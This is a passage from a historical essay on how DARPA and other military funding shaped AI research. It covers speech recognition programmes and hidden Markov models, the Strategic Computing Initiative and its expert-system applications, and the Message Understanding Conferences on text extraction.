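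The membership figures are good evidence against a general collapse of interest but weaker evidence about research, because a member could be a professor with a large laboratory or a programmer in another field who wanted to read the newsletter. The figures also don't include what members worked on. If every robotics researcher in SIGART had switched to medical programs in 1974, the total would have been the same. To find out whether the cuts changed the field's topics, a historian would have to count papers or dissertations by subject, before and after.

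The available evidence suggests that the withdrawal from machine translation did the most to change which problems researchers worked on. Three agencies had funded nearly all the American work and acted on the advice of one committee, so researchers who wanted to continue had almost no other source of funding. AI researchers in general had more options. When the Pentagon gave up some of its basic research in computer science, the NSF took over the programmes, which mainly changed who paid for them. Laboratories that stayed with DARPA kept the same sponsor, but it wanted military results. Robotics is the clearest case in which researchers lost their subject as well as their freedom because of that demand.

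## Speech recognition, from the 1971 programme to yearly scored tests

Unlike DARPA's earlier AI grants, its Speech Understanding Research programme, which ran from 1971 to 1976, began with a numerical target. Lawrence Roberts started the programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee under John Pierce, who had also chaired ALPAC. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) quotes Pierce's complaint that speech researchers behaved "not like scientists, but like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers".

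Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Allen Newell and J.C.R. Licklider, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words spoken in a quiet room. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues list the other conditions in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. Cooperative speakers would use a good microphone and ask only about a narrow subject, in an artificially restricted grammar. The system had to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and respond within a few times the length of the speech, on a computer far faster than most computers of the time. Even so, the advisers gave the system only "a moderate chance of success" by 1976.

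DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, and Roberts intended to continue for another five. The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon University, BBN, the Stanford Research Institute, the System Development Corporation and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

### The competing systems

Speech is hard for a computer to recognise because people run words together and never pronounce them in quite the same way twice. Erman and colleagues give the example of a listener who can't distinguish "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings". Those two uncertain words allow four phrases, including "tell Bob rings" and "till Bob brings", and a long sentence allows far too many to check one by one.

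Most of the teams used knowledge of language and of the subject under discussion to rule out possibilities. According to Paxton (1977), in *A Framework For Speech Understanding*, part of the project's goal was to build systems that made extensive use of grammar, meaning and context to recognise speech. This approach suited symbolic AI researchers, who were used to writing such knowledge down as rules.

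Hearsay-II, one of two systems from Carnegie Mellon, divided the work among separate programs, each with one kind of knowledge, such as how words sound or which words can follow one another. The programs shared their guesses through a common store called the *blackboard*. One program might post that a stretch of sound was the word "tell". A grammar program could then predict the next word, and a third could check that prediction against the recording. Hearsay-II worked on the most promising guesses first. Other researchers soon adapted the blackboard to different problems, including the analysis of images and of protein crystals.

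BBN's HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean", combined similar kinds of knowledge but used a single program to control them. It answered questions about business travel, such as the cost of a trip. The Stanford Research Institute never got its system fully working on a large vocabulary and ran it only with a simulated word recogniser.

HARPY, the other Carnegie Mellon system, stored every permitted sentence in advance as a path through a network. Erman and colleagues describe a toy version with six sentences. A user can say "please help" followed by "me" or "us", or "please show" followed by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". After "please show me", the program has only two words to consider. The full network, for 1,011 words, had 15,000 points and took 13 hours of computer time to build.

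HARPY compared the recording with this network from left to right. At each step it kept the path that matched best so far, along with any others that scored nearly as well, and dropped the rest. The more ambiguous the sound, the more paths it kept. This method, called *beam search*, typically checked only about 3% of the network.

### The 1976 tests and the end of the programme

The final tests measured how often each system produced the wrong database request for a sentence. A system could get a word wrong without being marked down if the request was still right. The "choice of next word" in this table is the average number of words the grammar allowed at each point, so a higher number generally means a harder task.

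| System | Laboratory | Subject | Choice of next word | Test sentences | Misunderstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARPY | Carnegie Mellon | Finding documents | 33 | 184 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | Finding documents | 33 or 46 | 22 | 9% or 26% |
| HWIM | BBN | Travel planning | 196 | 124 | 56% |
| SDC system | System Development Corporation | Retrieving data | 105 | 54 | 76% |

HARPY clearly met the target, using only about a tenth of the computing allowed. BBN's HWIM had about six times as many words to choose from at each point, and the teams used different speakers and recording conditions, so the table does not show that BBN's engineers did worse work than Carnegie Mellon's. HARPY's success was also narrow. Alspector and Dietterich (2020) point out in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* that its training and test recordings came from the same five people.

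Only HARPY and Hearsay-II were tested on the same task with the same data, so their comparison is the most informative. Erman and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II, accepted that HARPY was more accurate and faster. They thought it did better partly because it could keep more possibilities open, and partly because it had better rules for how sounds change where two words meet. HARPY also took little computing time to run, so its builders could test and correct it more often.

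DARPA and the researchers had not settled the details of the tests when the programme began, according to the National Research Council. Some researchers and some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. DARPA ended it without funding the second five years. Licklider believed the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". The computer scientist Mark Stefik took the episode as a warning against imposing short-term milestones on an immature field.

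The precise target did little to protect the programme. The advisers had specified the size of the vocabulary but not the difficulty of the grammar, so a sceptical official could attribute HARPY's 5% error rate to an easy task, and the researchers had no agreed measurement to cite in reply.

### Hidden Markov models and the work at IBM

HARPY owed much to Dragon, an earlier program by James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon. James and Janet Baker had become interested in speech at Rockefeller University in 1970. Rockefeller had no experts in speech understanding and no computer powerful enough, so they moved to Carnegie Mellon, where DARPA's programme supplied both. Most of their colleagues were trying to give computers knowledge of grammar and context. The Bakers relied on probabilities instead, and their system contained "Nothing but numbers", according to the journalist Simson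 Garfinkel, whom the National Research Council quotes.

Dragon used a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that the sounds in a recording are produced by a sequence of states the computer cannot observe directly, such as words or small parts of words. The model has one set of probabilities for moving from each state to the next, and another for the sounds each state produces. To recognise a sentence, the computer uses both sets to find the most probable sequence of states given the recording.

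Suppose a program that answers questions about a fleet has recognised the word "two" and then receives a blurred word that could be "ships" or "chips". People produce that sound 60% of the time when they say "chips" and 30% of the time when they say "ships". In the training sentences, however, "ships" follows "two" 9% of the time and "chips" only 1%. The program multiplies the two probabilities for each word, which gives 0.09 × 0.30 = 0.027 for "ships" and 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006 for "chips". It chooses "ships", although the sound alone favoured "chips" and no programmer wrote a rule about fleets.

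The usual training method, the Baum–Welch algorithm, estimates the probabilities from recordings. It starts with rough guesses, uses them to estimate which hidden states produced each sound, and recalculates the probabilities from those estimates. It repeats these steps until the probabilities barely change.

The mathematics also had a military origin. The National Research Council notes that scholars credit L.E. Baum and J.A. Eagon of the Institute for Defense Analyses with introducing the theory in the 1960s. Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* traces it to government-sponsored work on cryptography. Defence money therefore supported both the theory and the laboratory where Baker applied it to speech, but there is no sign that anyone in government planned to bring them together.

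According to Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, HARPY kept Dragon's network but dropped the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Its success in 1976 was therefore only partial evidence for hidden Markov models.

IBM continued to fund its own work on the statistical approach. The Bakers joined its research centre after receiving their doctorates in 1975. Frederick Jelinek's group there did important work on *n-gram* models, which predict each word from the one or two before it. Erman and colleagues noted that IBM's researchers aimed to rely much less than DARPA on a restricted grammar and subject. Church and Liberman recall a famous remark from the group that "every time I fire a linguist" the recogniser gets better.

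At IBM, the Bakers built a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary that took about an hour to decode one sentence. They left in 1979 because they thought the company was too slow to sell simpler products. After working at an Exxon subsidiary, they founded Dragon Systems in 1982. The company survived on custom projects, simpler products and government research contracts, and in 1986 it won the first of a series of DARPA contracts for continuous speech recognition. In 1997 it released Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a general dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, and IBM released a rival product within weeks.

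Alspector and Dietterich, whose article DARPA supported, treat the 1971 programme as a model of how to fund research because the agency set the goal and left the method open. The Bakers' freedom to ignore the prevailing approach supports that view. But Paxton's description of the goal suggests that the programme did favour a method, based on grammar and meaning. The approach that lasted came from the Bakers, two students who did not follow that method, and DARPA then stopped the funding when it might have built on their work.

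Statistical speech recognition would probably have developed without the 1971 programme, because IBM was willing to fund it. It might have taken longer, because the Bakers would have needed another laboratory with a large computer and IBM would have had fewer trained people to hire. DARPA more clearly influenced the general interest in speech. Several AI laboratories took up the subject on a large scale because Roberts offered them money.

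### How a common evaluation works

DARPA resumed large-scale funding for speech in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing, a much bigger programme in machine intelligence. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, made measurement central to the new work. Church and Hestness (2019) write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Because of the quarrel over the 1976 tests, DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on the rules in advance.

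The National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, ran the tests with DARPA. In a *common evaluation*, all the laboratories first receive the same training data, recordings with written transcripts, which they use to build and adjust their systems. On an agreed date they receive new recordings without transcripts, run their systems and send back the results. NIST compares these with the correct transcripts and scores every laboratory in the same way. The researchers then meet at a workshop to see the scores and explain what they did. DARPA can use the scores when deciding whose funding to renew, and the cycle starts again.

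Keeping the test data hidden matters because a program can do well on familiar recordings just by fitting their peculiarities. A common test also prevents laboratories from claiming that a rival had easier sentences. Orr and Kang argue that the arrangement made it easier for funders to trust the researchers, because funders no longer had to take a laboratory's word for its progress.

The usual score is the *word error rate*:

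word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose someone says "show all ships in the gulf" and the computer prints "show ships in the big golf". It left out "all", added "big" and replaced "gulf" with "golf". That makes three errors in six spoken words, a word error rate of 50%. The rate can exceed 100% if the computer adds enough extra words.

The word error rate gives every word equal weight, so missing "not" adds no more to the score than missing "the". The older measure counted misunderstood sentences. Hearsay-II's final version got at least one word wrong in 19% of its test sentences but misunderstood only 9%. A laboratory working to reduce word errors has less reason to study meaning than one whose sponsor counts misunderstandings. When DARPA adopted the word error rate, it moved closer to the problem IBM had been working on since the 1970s.

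### From ship queries to telephone calls

In Resource Management, the first of the major tests, volunteers read aloud questions about naval ships. The vocabulary was about 1,000 words, as in the 1971 programme, but the systems had to recognise speech from people whose voices were not in the training data. By the early 1990s the best systems got about 4% of the words wrong when they used a simple grammar that limited which words could follow each other.

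DARPA then moved to the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), in which people asked for flights in their own words. Spontaneous speech contains hesitations and false starts that read sentences lack. NIST also tested understanding by checking whether the system retrieved the right answer from a flight database. By the mid-1990s, the best systems had reduced the word error rate to 2% or 3%.

A parallel series of tests used newspaper articles read aloud, first with vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words and later with no fixed limit. By 1995 the best error rates were around 7%. Telephone conversations proved much harder. In the Switchboard collection, strangers chatted about everyday subjects over ordinary phone lines, and in the mid-1990s good systems got about 40% of the words wrong.

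These error rates fell substantially within each test over a few years, but they are not directly comparable between tests, because DARPA tended to introduce a harder test as scores on the old one improved. The rate rose from 3% on air travel to 40% on telephone calls because the material changed. Faster computers and larger collections of recordings helped, so testing alone does not explain the improvement within each test.

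DARPA could steer research directly by choosing the tests. When it replaced ship queries with telephone conversations, the laboratories it paid had to switch too. Businesses wanted some of the same technology. The brokerage firm Charles Schwab used DARPA-funded technology for a telephone service that recognised the names of 13,000 securities. Companies would probably have worked on dictation and telephone services without DARPA, but they had less reason to collect thousands of recordings and share them with competitors.

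By October 2016 Microsoft was reporting an error rate on Switchboard of about 6%, roughly the rate at which human transcribers disagreed with the reference transcript. Church and Hestness warn against concluding that the machine was as good as a person. When two people transcribe a mumbled word differently, both versions may be reasonable. Computers also make mistakes that no person would make, but the error rate includes both kinds of disagreement.

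### Whether the tests narrowed research

Supporters of common evaluations stress that the tests spread good ideas quickly. The National Research Council found that every participant rapidly adopted the most successful techniques, which soon reached commercial products. Interactive AI Magazine, summarising an account that Wayne wrote with the linguist Mark Liberman, calls the method "powerful, efficient, and easy to administer". Wayne was describing his own programme, but laboratories that DARPA did not fund also took part, including groups from AT&T, the University of Cambridge and the French laboratory LIMSI. Their participation is good evidence that the tests influenced the field beyond DARPA's contractors.

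The same process may have discouraged unusual approaches. The National Research Council reports this concern, along with the complaint that DARPA was putting less emphasis on basic research. Orr and Kang write that AI researchers disliked the loss of freedom and compared it to "being in first grade again". They also describe laboratories that checked their systems every hour against recordings they had set aside, and improved them in many small steps.

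Yearly scoring can make small improvements safer than new methods. For example, a laboratory might be able to cut its standard system's error rate from 10% to 9% in a year by adjusting it, while a new method would start at 15% but reach 5% after four years of work. If the laboratory needs its funding renewed next year, it may not be able to risk the higher error rate, even though the new method is better in the long run.

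But a common test can also help outsiders. Carnegie Mellon could compare HARPY with Hearsay-II on the same recordings, so HARPY's builders didn't have to persuade anyone that its simpler design was respectable. Church and Liberman similarly think that shared tests helped neural networks, because sceptics could see the results for themselves. Whether a test narrows research depends partly on how long a funder will wait for a new method to catch up.

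It is hard to tell how much DARPA's tests contributed to the convergence on hidden Markov models. IBM had chosen statistical methods before the tests existed, and the methods worked well. Other laboratories might have copied them anyway after reading IBM's papers or trying its products. The tests probably made the change faster and more complete, because laboratories that kept using handwritten rules got worse public scores than their rivals every year.

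Church and others campaigned for statistical methods in language research. He later wrote that they had wanted only "a seat at the table", but had succeeded so well that little room was left for anything else. In the early 1990s few papers on computational linguistics had a section on evaluation, but a decade later almost all did. By then DARPA had extended scored tests to written text.

Jack Godfrey, who helped create Switchboard, observed a large gap between systems' scores on standard tests and their performance on the tasks that government and industry cared about. A recogniser trained on one kind of recording often did badly on another. Funders responded by asking for systems that could adapt to new material or learn a language from very little data, as IARPA later did in its Babel programme.

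DARPA's funding for speech fell in the late 1990s. According to Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, in 2001 the agency withdrew money from systems that hold spoken conversations. After the attacks of 11 September it concentrated on interpreting large volumes of foreign speech and text, mainly for security. Thousands of researchers still attended speech conferences, and many worked on subjects outside the security programme, such as detecting emotion in a voice. DARPA could still change what its contractors studied, but speech research now had enough other sponsors and customers to continue without it.

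## The Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993

DARPA returned to speech research in 1984 as part of Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme announced in October 1983. The programme aimed to build machines that could see, understand language and reason, and to turn them into military products. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts DARPA's spending on it at just over $1 billion, in addition to its normal computing budget. DARPA commissioned this history but withdrew its funding before the book was finished.

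The idea came from Robert Kahn, the director of IPTO, who had helped build the Arpanet. Kahn believed that the tight budgets of the 1970s had left universities with more good researchers than anyone was funding. He wanted to fund better chips, faster computers and AI software, and expected military uses to follow, though he thought nobody could predict them. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, supported the research but was sure that Congress would not pay for it without specific products and dates.

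Cooper largely got his way. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly recruited from Xerox, rewrite the proposal around three applications, one for each service. The Army would get a driverless scout vehicle, which required research on computer vision. The Air Force would get the Pilot's Associate, a cockpit adviser that needed speech recognition. The Navy would get a battle management system that could answer questions in ordinary English. All three also depended on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules, and on parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors. The best expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second, while DARPA promised systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second.

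Congress was mainly worried about Japan. In 1981 the Japanese government had announced its Fifth Generation project, which also aimed at AI running on much faster computers. In a 1983 book, Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take over the field. Kahn and Cooper had visited Japan and thought it was far behind, but Cooper used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he recalled. A senior congressional aide urged DARPA to spend more than the $50 million it had requested for the first year.

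The armed services had not asked for the plan, which researchers had helped to shape. Michael Dertouzos of MIT said that he was among those who put the ideas together. Allen Newell said, "The guys who ran IPTO were ourselves." Kahn's version of the plan was close to selection because it would have funded what the leading laboratories already wanted to do, while Cooper's applications were meant to steer the research.

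DARPA had no reliable way to make the applications work. It started them at about the same time as the research they depended on, so engineers had to base their designs on technology that did not yet exist. The Good Science Project, an organisation concerned with how science is funded, points out that the managers of the applications had no authority over the managers of the underlying research, so they could not insist that a vision or speech project produce what they needed.

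### The objections

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began as an electronic discussion group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Its members argued that Strategic Computing would lead to "killer robots", and that anyone who worked on its chips or theory would be helping to build them. They also objected to letting a machine decide whom to attack. They said a scout vehicle could easily become a robot tank, and asked what computer would recognise friendly soldiers or children in the tank's path.

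Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was most afraid of nuclear war. In March 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, and many critics suspected that Strategic Computing was a way to hide part of its cost. CPSR members Terry Winograd, a prominent AI researcher, and Severo Ornstein argued that computers were too unreliable and unpredictable to control nuclear weapons. Ornstein said that AI had been "full of false promises and hype".

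DARPA's response did little to reassure them. Two senators asked Cooper whether a president would have time to decide before an automatic missile defence opened fire. He dismissed the question as hypothetical, although he doubted that missile defence could work. DARPA's replies to researchers mostly addressed a different complaint, that the money would go to the same few universities as before. The agency said there was more work than those universities could handle and that everyone would have to compete for it.

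Roland and Shiman found no evidence that Strategic Computing was a front for missile defence. But the critics had correctly guessed that DARPA might also want autonomous weapons. In 1986 it added a "smart weapons" project for aircraft and munitions that would find and attack targets on their own far behind enemy lines.

Other critics doubted that the technology was ready. In December 1984, a Pentagon panel reviewing the military uses of the new computers endorsed DARPA's applications, but panel members Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett dissented on AI. Brooks had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, and Everett was president of the defence research company MITRE. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems nobody was ready to solve. He recommended more powerful microcomputers instead, which manufacturers were already improving for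 ordinary customers. The dissent had no effect on the programme, which Congress had already approved.

### Expert systems and LISP machines

An expert system has two main parts. The *knowledge base* holds facts and rules collected from specialists, and the *inference engine* applies the rules to a particular case. Suppose a naval system has these two rules:

1. If a ship's main radar is broken, the ship cannot provide air defence.
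2. If a ship cannot provide air defence, do not choose it to escort a carrier.

If a destroyer's radar is broken, the program can apply the first rule and then the second to conclude that the destroyer should not escort a carrier. This is called *forward chaining*. In *backward chaining*, the program starts with the question of whether the destroyer is a suitable escort, looks for rules that would settle it, and works back to the facts it needs to check.

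Feigenbaum argued that the quality of such a system depended above all on how much expert knowledge it contained. Collecting that knowledge was slow, and the 475 rules in Stanford's medical program MYCIN took twenty person-years to produce. To save some of the effort, programmers removed MYCIN's medical rules and kept the rest as a *shell*, to which other people could add rules about their own subjects.

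Companies were enthusiastic about expert systems before Strategic Computing began. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon delivered a program called XCON to the Digital Equipment Corporation in 1980. It worked out which components belonged in each computer a customer ordered, and by the middle of the decade Digital estimated that the program saved $40 million a year.

DARPA wanted a much more general shell that all its applications could use. In 1984 it gave contracts to two California start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. Feigenbaum had helped found Teknowledge and sat on IntelliCorp's board. IntelliCorp agreed to combine about a dozen abilities in one tool, including planning, reasoning about hypothetical situations and explaining its conclusions. Roland and Shiman note that the company was already going to develop its existing shell further, so DARPA made a planned project more ambitious.

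Neither company produced the general tool. Teknowledge's shell was late and hard to sell, partly because it was written in LISP. General Motors, a major investor, wanted its expert systems in the more widely used language C, but Teknowledge's second DARPA contract barred it from spending the money on a conversion. Jack Schwartz, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, believed that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks and shared no general principle that a shell could capture. He told both companies to expect no further funding after their current contracts.

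The makers of LISP machines did worse. These expensive computers were built to run LISP, the language most American AI researchers used, and companies such as Symbolics sold them to laboratories and to businesses that wanted expert systems. DARPA bought LISP machines for its researchers and helped develop new ones. According to the Good Science Project, the agency approved $6 million in 1983 for Texas Instruments to put a LISP processor on a single chip, provided the company spent the same amount on software.

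Within a few years, general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others could do the same work for less, and the market for LISP machines collapsed. The National Research Council describes that market as clearly tied to Strategic Computing. DARPA's money probably amplified both the boom and the collapse. But workstations were improving because engineers of all kinds were buying them, and a specialised machine with far fewer customers would have struggled to keep up regardless of who funded AI.

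### The Pilot's Associate

DARPA described the Pilot's Associate as something like R2-D2, the robot that helps a pilot in *Star Wars*. Five expert systems would plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. They had to fit in a cockpit and work in real time during flight.

In 1986 DARPA funded two teams to build a cockpit adviser, awarding $13.2 million to one led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. Air Force scientists in Ohio supervised the work. Both companies added their own money because they hoped the experience would help them win the contract for the next fighter, a motive that had little to do with advancing AI.

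Lockheed demonstrated its system in a simulator in March 1988. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. The system needed 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight. Its developers were not worried, because they expected parallel computers to make it fast enough in a few years. McDonnell's team did poorly.

DARPA then ordered the Air Force to stop experimenting and deliver a product that could run on available computers, according to Roland and Shiman. A presidential commission had asked the agency in 1986 to build more prototypes, and Congress wanted results. The Good Science Project says the Air Force itself chose to make the change after a good demonstration, but Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist who helped manage the project, remembered it as a shock. Until then, he wrote, the team had been free to "explore,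 create, postulate, and fail".

Lockheed's engineers turned to a more conservative design. The final demonstration, in June 1992, was officially an "unqualified success", but Lizza thought the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such system had entered service by the end of the decade.

Each expert system also pursued its own objective, so the pilot sometimes received conflicting advice. Lockheed had to invent a way for the program to infer what the pilot was trying to do. In a 1991 paper, Lizza and the project's chief engineer, Sheila Banks, wrote that the team had often needed "nonexistent technology". The team lacked good methods for reasoning with uncertain information, for modelling a pilot's behaviour and for checking that a large set of rules was correct.

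Banks and Lizza thought finding these gaps was part of the project's purpose, since the project was supposed to pull research forward. Cooper had hoped for this. But by the time the project had identified the problems, DARPA was spending less on solving them. Its computing office cut funding for AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

### Naval battle management

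The Navy's project went better. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, DARPA's contractors set up a test system in a room near the operations centre. It received the same data as the headquarters but could not affect operations. Experienced officers tried each version and told the developers what to change.

FRESH, the first of five planned expert systems, kept track of which ships were ready for duty and helped the staff assign them. Officers could question it in English, using a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. The developers installed a prototype in June 1986. By the following year it could do in 90 minutes what usually took the staff 15 hours, and the Navy was using it routinely.

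Carnegie Mellon built a second system for the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, to warn of threats and recommend responses. The work continued a project that Newell and his colleagues had begun for the Navy in the 1970s. Much of the information the system needed was secret, and the researchers neither had security clearances nor wanted them. They wrote the program with made-up data and sent it twice a year to a naval laboratory in San Diego, where staff added the real data, then removed it before returning the program. The Navy found the system useful, although it was too slow to keep up with events.

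Working closely with the officers helped, but the task was also easier than the Air Force's. Planners used to waiting 15 hours could tolerate a slower program than a fighter pilot could. FRESH needed less new science than the Pilot's Associate, and the Navy could start using it before the other four systems existed. The application that worked best therefore put relatively little pressure on researchers to invent anything.

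### Where the money went

The National Research Council published figures for federal spending on AI from 1984 to 1988, including Strategic Computing. Grouped by sponsor and type of work, they give these totals in millions of dollars:

| | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Military, basic research | 32.1 | 51 |
| Military, applied research | 56.5 | 178 |
| Civilian, basic research | 12 | 35 |
| Civilian, applied research | 5 | 10 |
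| Total | 105.6 | 274 |

Total spending grew about 2.6 times in four years. Military spending rose from $88.6 million (32.1 + 56.5) to $229 million (51 + 178) but remained 84% of the total, because civilian agencies increased their spending at about the same rate. Applied research grew faster than the total, from $61.5 million to $188 million, and its share rose from 58% to 69%.

The change was sharper within the military budget, where $121.5 million of the $140.4 million that the Pentagon added went to applied research. Civilian agencies put most of their extra money into basic research, and the military share of basic AI research fell from 73% to 59%.

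These figures exaggerate the growth of AI itself because they include $49 million for Strategic Computing in 1984. That was almost all of the $50 million DARPA had requested for the entire programme, and much of that money was for chips and computers. Without Strategic Computing, the military share is lower but still steady, at 70% in 1984 and 72% in 1988. The applied share more than doubles, from 22% to 46%, so the move towards applications extended beyond that programme.

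The National Research Council calls these budget categories "somewhat arbitrary", so the recipients of the money are more informative. About 60% of Strategic Computing's funds went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies. DARPA was now paying these companies to learn AI, as well as funding its favoured university laboratories.

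### DART and the claim that it repaid the investment

DARPA's supporters often point to DART, a logistics program that the American military used to plan transport during the 1991 Gulf War. A popular claim, usually attributed to DARPA itself, is that DART alone repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in thirty years.

Roland and Shiman report a much smaller claim, that DART "is said to have contributed enough" to the war to justify what DARPA spent on AI during Strategic Computing. They do not say who made the claim or give a calculation.

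Even the smaller claim would be hard to prove. According to the National Research Council, DARPA spent about $735 million on AI and Strategic Computing between 1984 and 1988 alone. To show that DART repaid this, someone would have to compare the cost of moving troops and supplies with and without it, then subtract what the Pentagon would have saved by buying ordinary planning software. Helping to win a war may be worth a great deal, but it is not a financial saving that can be counted against a research budget. DART is good evidence that AI planning methods had become useful to the military, but the claim that it repaid DARPA's spending is better treated as advocacy until someone calculates the savings.

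### What lasted

DARPA never formally ended Strategic Computing. It stopped publishing annual reports on it after 1988 and gradually moved the work on parallel computers into a government-wide programme called High Performance Computing. The new programme showcased scientific calculations such as weather modelling, and "machine intelligence" was no longer the goal. Thinking Machines, the best known of the parallel computer companies DARPA had supported, eventually stopped making hardware.

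Schwartz had encouraged this change. He compared the original plan to a swimmer who picks a destination and struggles towards it against the current. He thought DARPA's budget was too small for that, when IBM had to spend a billion dollars a year to keep up with Japan in mainframe computers alone. After several years in which DARPA had tried to steer research, he wanted it to act like a surfer, who waits for a good wave and rides it. This meant cutting most AI projects, including the Army's driverless vehicle, and spending more on parallel computers, with a little for newer ideas such as neural networks.

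The program's most lasting results were in speech recognition and language understanding. Both met or exceeded the targets set in 1983, and companies later sold products based on them. DARPA also estimated in 1988 that it had helped 100 people earn doctorates and 120 earn master's degrees, and these graduates could work on AI for any employer.

Researchers largely gave up on the general-purpose expert system, but businesses kept the specialised kind. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate that more than 12,000 separate expert systems were in use. Their owners paid for them because they were useful, as Digital had done with XCON before Strategic Computing existed. Without DARPA, expert systems would very probably still have boomed in the 1980s, and companies would still have been disappointed when they found out how quickly the rules went out of date.

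The Japanese project also makes it harder to blame or credit the Pentagon for the programme's main idea. Japan's civilian government was trying to combine AI with parallel computers two years before DARPA announced its plan, and did not overtake the United States by doing so. The influence of military sponsorship is clearer in the programme's applications and contractors. A civilian agency would have had little reason to ask for a cockpit adviser or a fleet planner, or to bring so many defence companies into the field.

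## Scored evaluations of text and translation systems, 1987–2010

Much military information arrives as written reports, and in the 1980s the US Navy wanted programs that could extract facts from them. In 1987 the Naval Ocean Systems Center began the Message Understanding Conferences (MUCs), with support from DARPA. The conferences came to use shared training data and hidden test data, as DARPA's speech tests did, and a laboratory could attend only if it entered a system. Over the next two decades DARPA and its partners set similar tests for programs that searched or translated text.

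### Filling in forms about terrorism

At the first conference, each group recorded the contents of naval messages in its own format, and nobody scored the results. The organisers of the second, in 1989, chose a task called *template filling*. A program had to find every event of a certain kind and fill in a form about it, with slots for details such as the time, the place and who was responsible.

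Grishman and Sundheim, two of the organisers, describe the task's development in *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation*. The 1989 form had ten slots and covered naval sightings and engagements. In 1991 the subject changed to terrorism in Central and South America, and the form grew to 18 slots. The articles came from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign news for the American government.

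One article reported the kidnapping of a Colombian senator, Federico Estrada Vélez, in April 1990. The program had to enter the date, the type of incident, the city (Medellín), the victim's name and occupation, and the group responsible, the Extraditables. The article mentioned the group only in its second paragraph, which reported that they had telephoned the police and the media to claim the kidnapping, so the program had to identify both paragraphs as describing the same event.

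The organisers compared each form with one that people had filled in, and calculated two scores:

recall = slots filled correctly / slots filled in the answer key

precision = slots filled correctly / slots the program filled

If the answer key has ten filled slots and a program fills eight, six of them correctly, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. A program that fills only the easiest slots can have high precision but will have low recall.

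Researchers at SRI International, the former Stanford Research Institute, changed their approach because of these tests. Their first system, TACITUS, worked out the grammar of each sentence and then used logic to infer what the text meant. In 1991, it took 36 hours to process 100 messages. The University of Massachusetts did well that year with a much simpler program. For the 1992 test, SRI replaced TACITUS with FASTUS, which searched for short patterns of words and needed 11 minutes. In *SRI International FASTUS System*, Appelt, Bear and colleagues called it a significant departure from earlier designs.

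SRI's work is a clear example of a sponsor's test changing a laboratory's methods. Its researchers gave up trying to understand every sentence because the test did not require it. They wrote their patterns by hand, so the change was not a move to statistics.

### How names became a research task

By 1993 the organisers had added articles in English and Japanese about joint ventures and electronic circuit manufacturing. The forms had become elaborate, with 47 slots for joint ventures and more than 40 pages of instructions. Most laboratories spent six months preparing, and much of that work was useful only for the one test. The best system reached 57% recall and 64% precision.

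In December 1993 seven researchers and six government representatives met at DARPA's request to plan the sixth conference. They wanted at least one task that programs could soon do well and that would be useful for texts on any subject. They chose what is now called *named-entity recognition*, in which a program marks the names of people, organisations and places in a text. The final version of the task also included times, sums of money and percentages.

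Names can be hard to recognise because the same word may refer to a person or a company. One practice sentence mentioned Martin Puris, the president of an advertising agency called Ammirati & Puris. The program had to mark the first "Puris" as part of a person's name and the second as part of a company's name. In the 1995 test, 15 of the 16 participating groups attempted the task. Nearly half scored above 90% on both recall and precision, and the best system reached 96% and 97% respectively.

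DARPA also wanted the conference to encourage deeper understanding of language. The planners worried that laboratories were relying too much on pattern matching, as SRI now did. They proposed three harder tests: deciding which phrases refer to the same thing, which sense of a word the writer meant, and how the parts of a sentence relate to each other. But volunteers had trouble with all three when they tried to prepare the answers for a short newspaper article. The dictionary they used, for example, divided some words into senses too similar to tell apart consistently. The organisers kept only the first test, and seven groups entered it.

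The tests favoured shallow methods even when DARPA asked for something else. A shared evaluation needs an answer key that people can agree on, and it is much easier to produce one for the names in a text than for what the text means.

Named-entity recognition spread beyond DARPA's contractors. The announcement for a 2003 academic contest, *Language-Independent Named Entity Recognition (II)*, cites the 1995 conference as background. The contest required entrants to use machine learning and added a category for miscellaneous names. Other researchers adapted the task to find gene and protein names in biology papers.

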